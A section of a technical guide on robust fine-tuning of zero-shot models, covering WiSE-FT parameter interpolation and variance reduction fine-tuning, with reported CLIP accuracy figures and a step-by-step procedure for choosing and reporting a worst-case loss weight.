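### Interpolating after training

WiSE-FT, the method of Wortsman and colleagues, needs only one fine-tuning run. It averages the parameters of the zero-shot model, θ₀, and the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1 .$$

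The averaged model is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. Trying a new α only requires averaging the two models' parameters and running the validation set again, so searching a fine grid takes very little compute. The averaged model is no slower to use than the original.

The formula contains no worst-case loss, so α doesn't weight that loss against the average loss. If θ₁ comes from ordinary fine-tuning, α = 1 gives the model at w = 0, and lowering α moves it back towards a model that was not trained on the fine-tuning data. This often helps on shifted images, but it doesn't necessarily help a group on which the model does poorly. Zero-shot CLIP, for example, had a worst-group accuracy of only 25.9% on Waterbirds.

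Averaging the parameters of two networks trained from different random starting points typically gives a model no better than chance. WiSE-FT works because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned parameters. With a large CLIP model on ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning gave 86.2% ID and 68.6% mean OOD accuracy, and α = 0.5 gave 86.8% and 76.9%. Choosing the best α separately for each measure gave 87.1% and 77.4%. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when the developer knows nothing about the target domain. WiSE-FT also raised OOD scores by 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam, while ID scores fell by at most 0.3 points.

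Changing the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points but accuracy under shift by as much as 8 points. This is another reason to hold everything else fixed in a search, since someone who retunes the learning rate at each w could easily mistake an effect of this kind for an effect of the weight.

Interpolation still leaves a trade-off. In 2024, Zhu, Cui and Zhang, in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, examined a related method that averages the two models' predicted probabilities instead of their parameters. With CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the best coefficient for ID accuracy was 0.5 and the best for OOD accuracy was 0.3:

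| α | ID accuracy | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 61.1 |
| 0.3 | 78.6 | 61.8 |
| 0.4 | 81.0 | 61.6 |
| 0.5 | 82.2 | 60.2 |

Choosing α for the best OOD accuracy leaves ID accuracy 3.6 points below its best, while choosing it for the best ID accuracy leaves OOD accuracy 1.6 points below its best. Setting α = 0.4 looks like a better compromise, with ID accuracy 1.2 points below its best and OOD accuracy 0.2 points below. A rule that allows ID accuracy to fall up to 1.5 points below its best would select this value.

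Their remedy, variance reduction fine-tuning (VRF), uses a different coefficient for each image:

1. Collect the training images that the fine-tuned model classifies correctly and the zero-shot model gets wrong. Store the fine-tuned encoder's output for each.
2. For a new image, measure the distance d from its encoding to the stored ones. VRF uses the kth nearest instead of the very nearest, with k equal to 0.1% of the stored set, so that one mislabelled image has little influence.
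3. Give the fine-tuned model's prediction a weight of 1/(1 + exp((d − a)/b)) and the zero-shot model's prediction the rest.

With a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the fine-tuned model gets 73% of the weight for an image at distance 0.9 and 46% for one at distance 1.6. The nearest test images mostly showed fine-grained species, which zero-shot CLIP often confuses. The furthest included tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

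VRF reached 82.3% ID and 61.8% OOD, matching the table's best ID and OOD results at once. Zhu and colleagues chose a and b on ID validation data alone. Averaging parameters, with α also chosen on ID data, gave 82.5% and 60.6%, so VRF was 1.2 points higher OOD and 0.2 points lower ID. VRF requires storing and running two models instead of one, which doubles the compute for each prediction. Like WiSE-FT, it depends on a zero-shot model that already has some accuracy on the task.

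After a sweep over w, each fine-tuned model can also be interpolated with the zero-shot model. Seven values of w and eleven values of α give 77 candidates from seven runs. The highest of 77 noisy validation scores will overstate the selected model's performance more than the highest of seven, so it's safer to fix α at 0.5 or to search over it only for the chosen w.

### A procedure to follow

The run counts in this table assume seven weights and three seeds, except that the bootstrap uses 25 resamples in place of the seeds:

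| Procedure | Training runs | Output | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 21 | A score at each weight | Picks a winner from noise, or misses the useful range |
| Budget applied to a grid | 21, plus a few to refine the choice | The best worst case within a stated cost | The cost on new data can exceed the margin |
| Bootstrap frontier | 175 | A curve of mean loss against variance | Too expensive for full fine-tuning |
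| Bilevel learning | 3 | One model with one learned setting, and no curve | Overfits the validation set |
| Interpolation | 3 | A curve over α instead of w | Needs a useful zero-shot model |

For most fine-tuning projects, a coarse grid with a budget seems the best choice. It shows the whole trade-off, and the rule for choosing is easy to state in advance. Bilevel learning makes more sense when there are many settings to tune, such as a separate radius for each group. The bootstrap suits a linear classifier that trains in seconds. Interpolation takes so little compute that it is worth trying every time, and it gives a baseline that a worst-case term ought to beat.

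After the two-run checks described earlier, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. **Write down the rule before training.** For example: "Among the weights whose mean ID validation accuracy is within 1 point of w = 0, find the lowest mean worst-group loss. Then take the smallest of these weights whose loss is within one standard error of it." Decide now which data to use for choosing and which to keep for the final test.
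2. **Train at w = 0 with three seeds.** Average each model with the zero-shot one at α = 0.5, if there is a zero-shot model, and record the scores of both versions.
3. **Train at w = 0.03, 0.09, 0.23, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with the same three seeds.** Keep the learning rate, number of epochs, batch size and weight decay fixed.
4. **Plot average loss and worst-case loss against w, with one point per run.** If the differences between weights are no larger than the differences between seeds, keep w = 0 or collect more validation data.
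5. **Apply the budget and the rule.** If the curve is steep around the chosen weight, train at one or two more weights on either side of it and apply the rule again.
6. **Test once.** Score the chosen model, the w = 0 model and the interpolated baseline on the data set aside in step 1. Check whether the loss of average accuracy is still within the margin, since the limit applied only to the validation data.

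The write-up should include the whole curve from w = 0 to w = 1, including the weights that did badly, because a reader with a different budget may want a different weight. It should also give the number of runs, the settings held fixed, and the result for each seed, or at least the spread across seeds. Readers also need to know where the validation data came from, how many examples each group has, and whether any of them were also used in training. The write-up should include the rule for choosing w and anything that changed after the first results came in.
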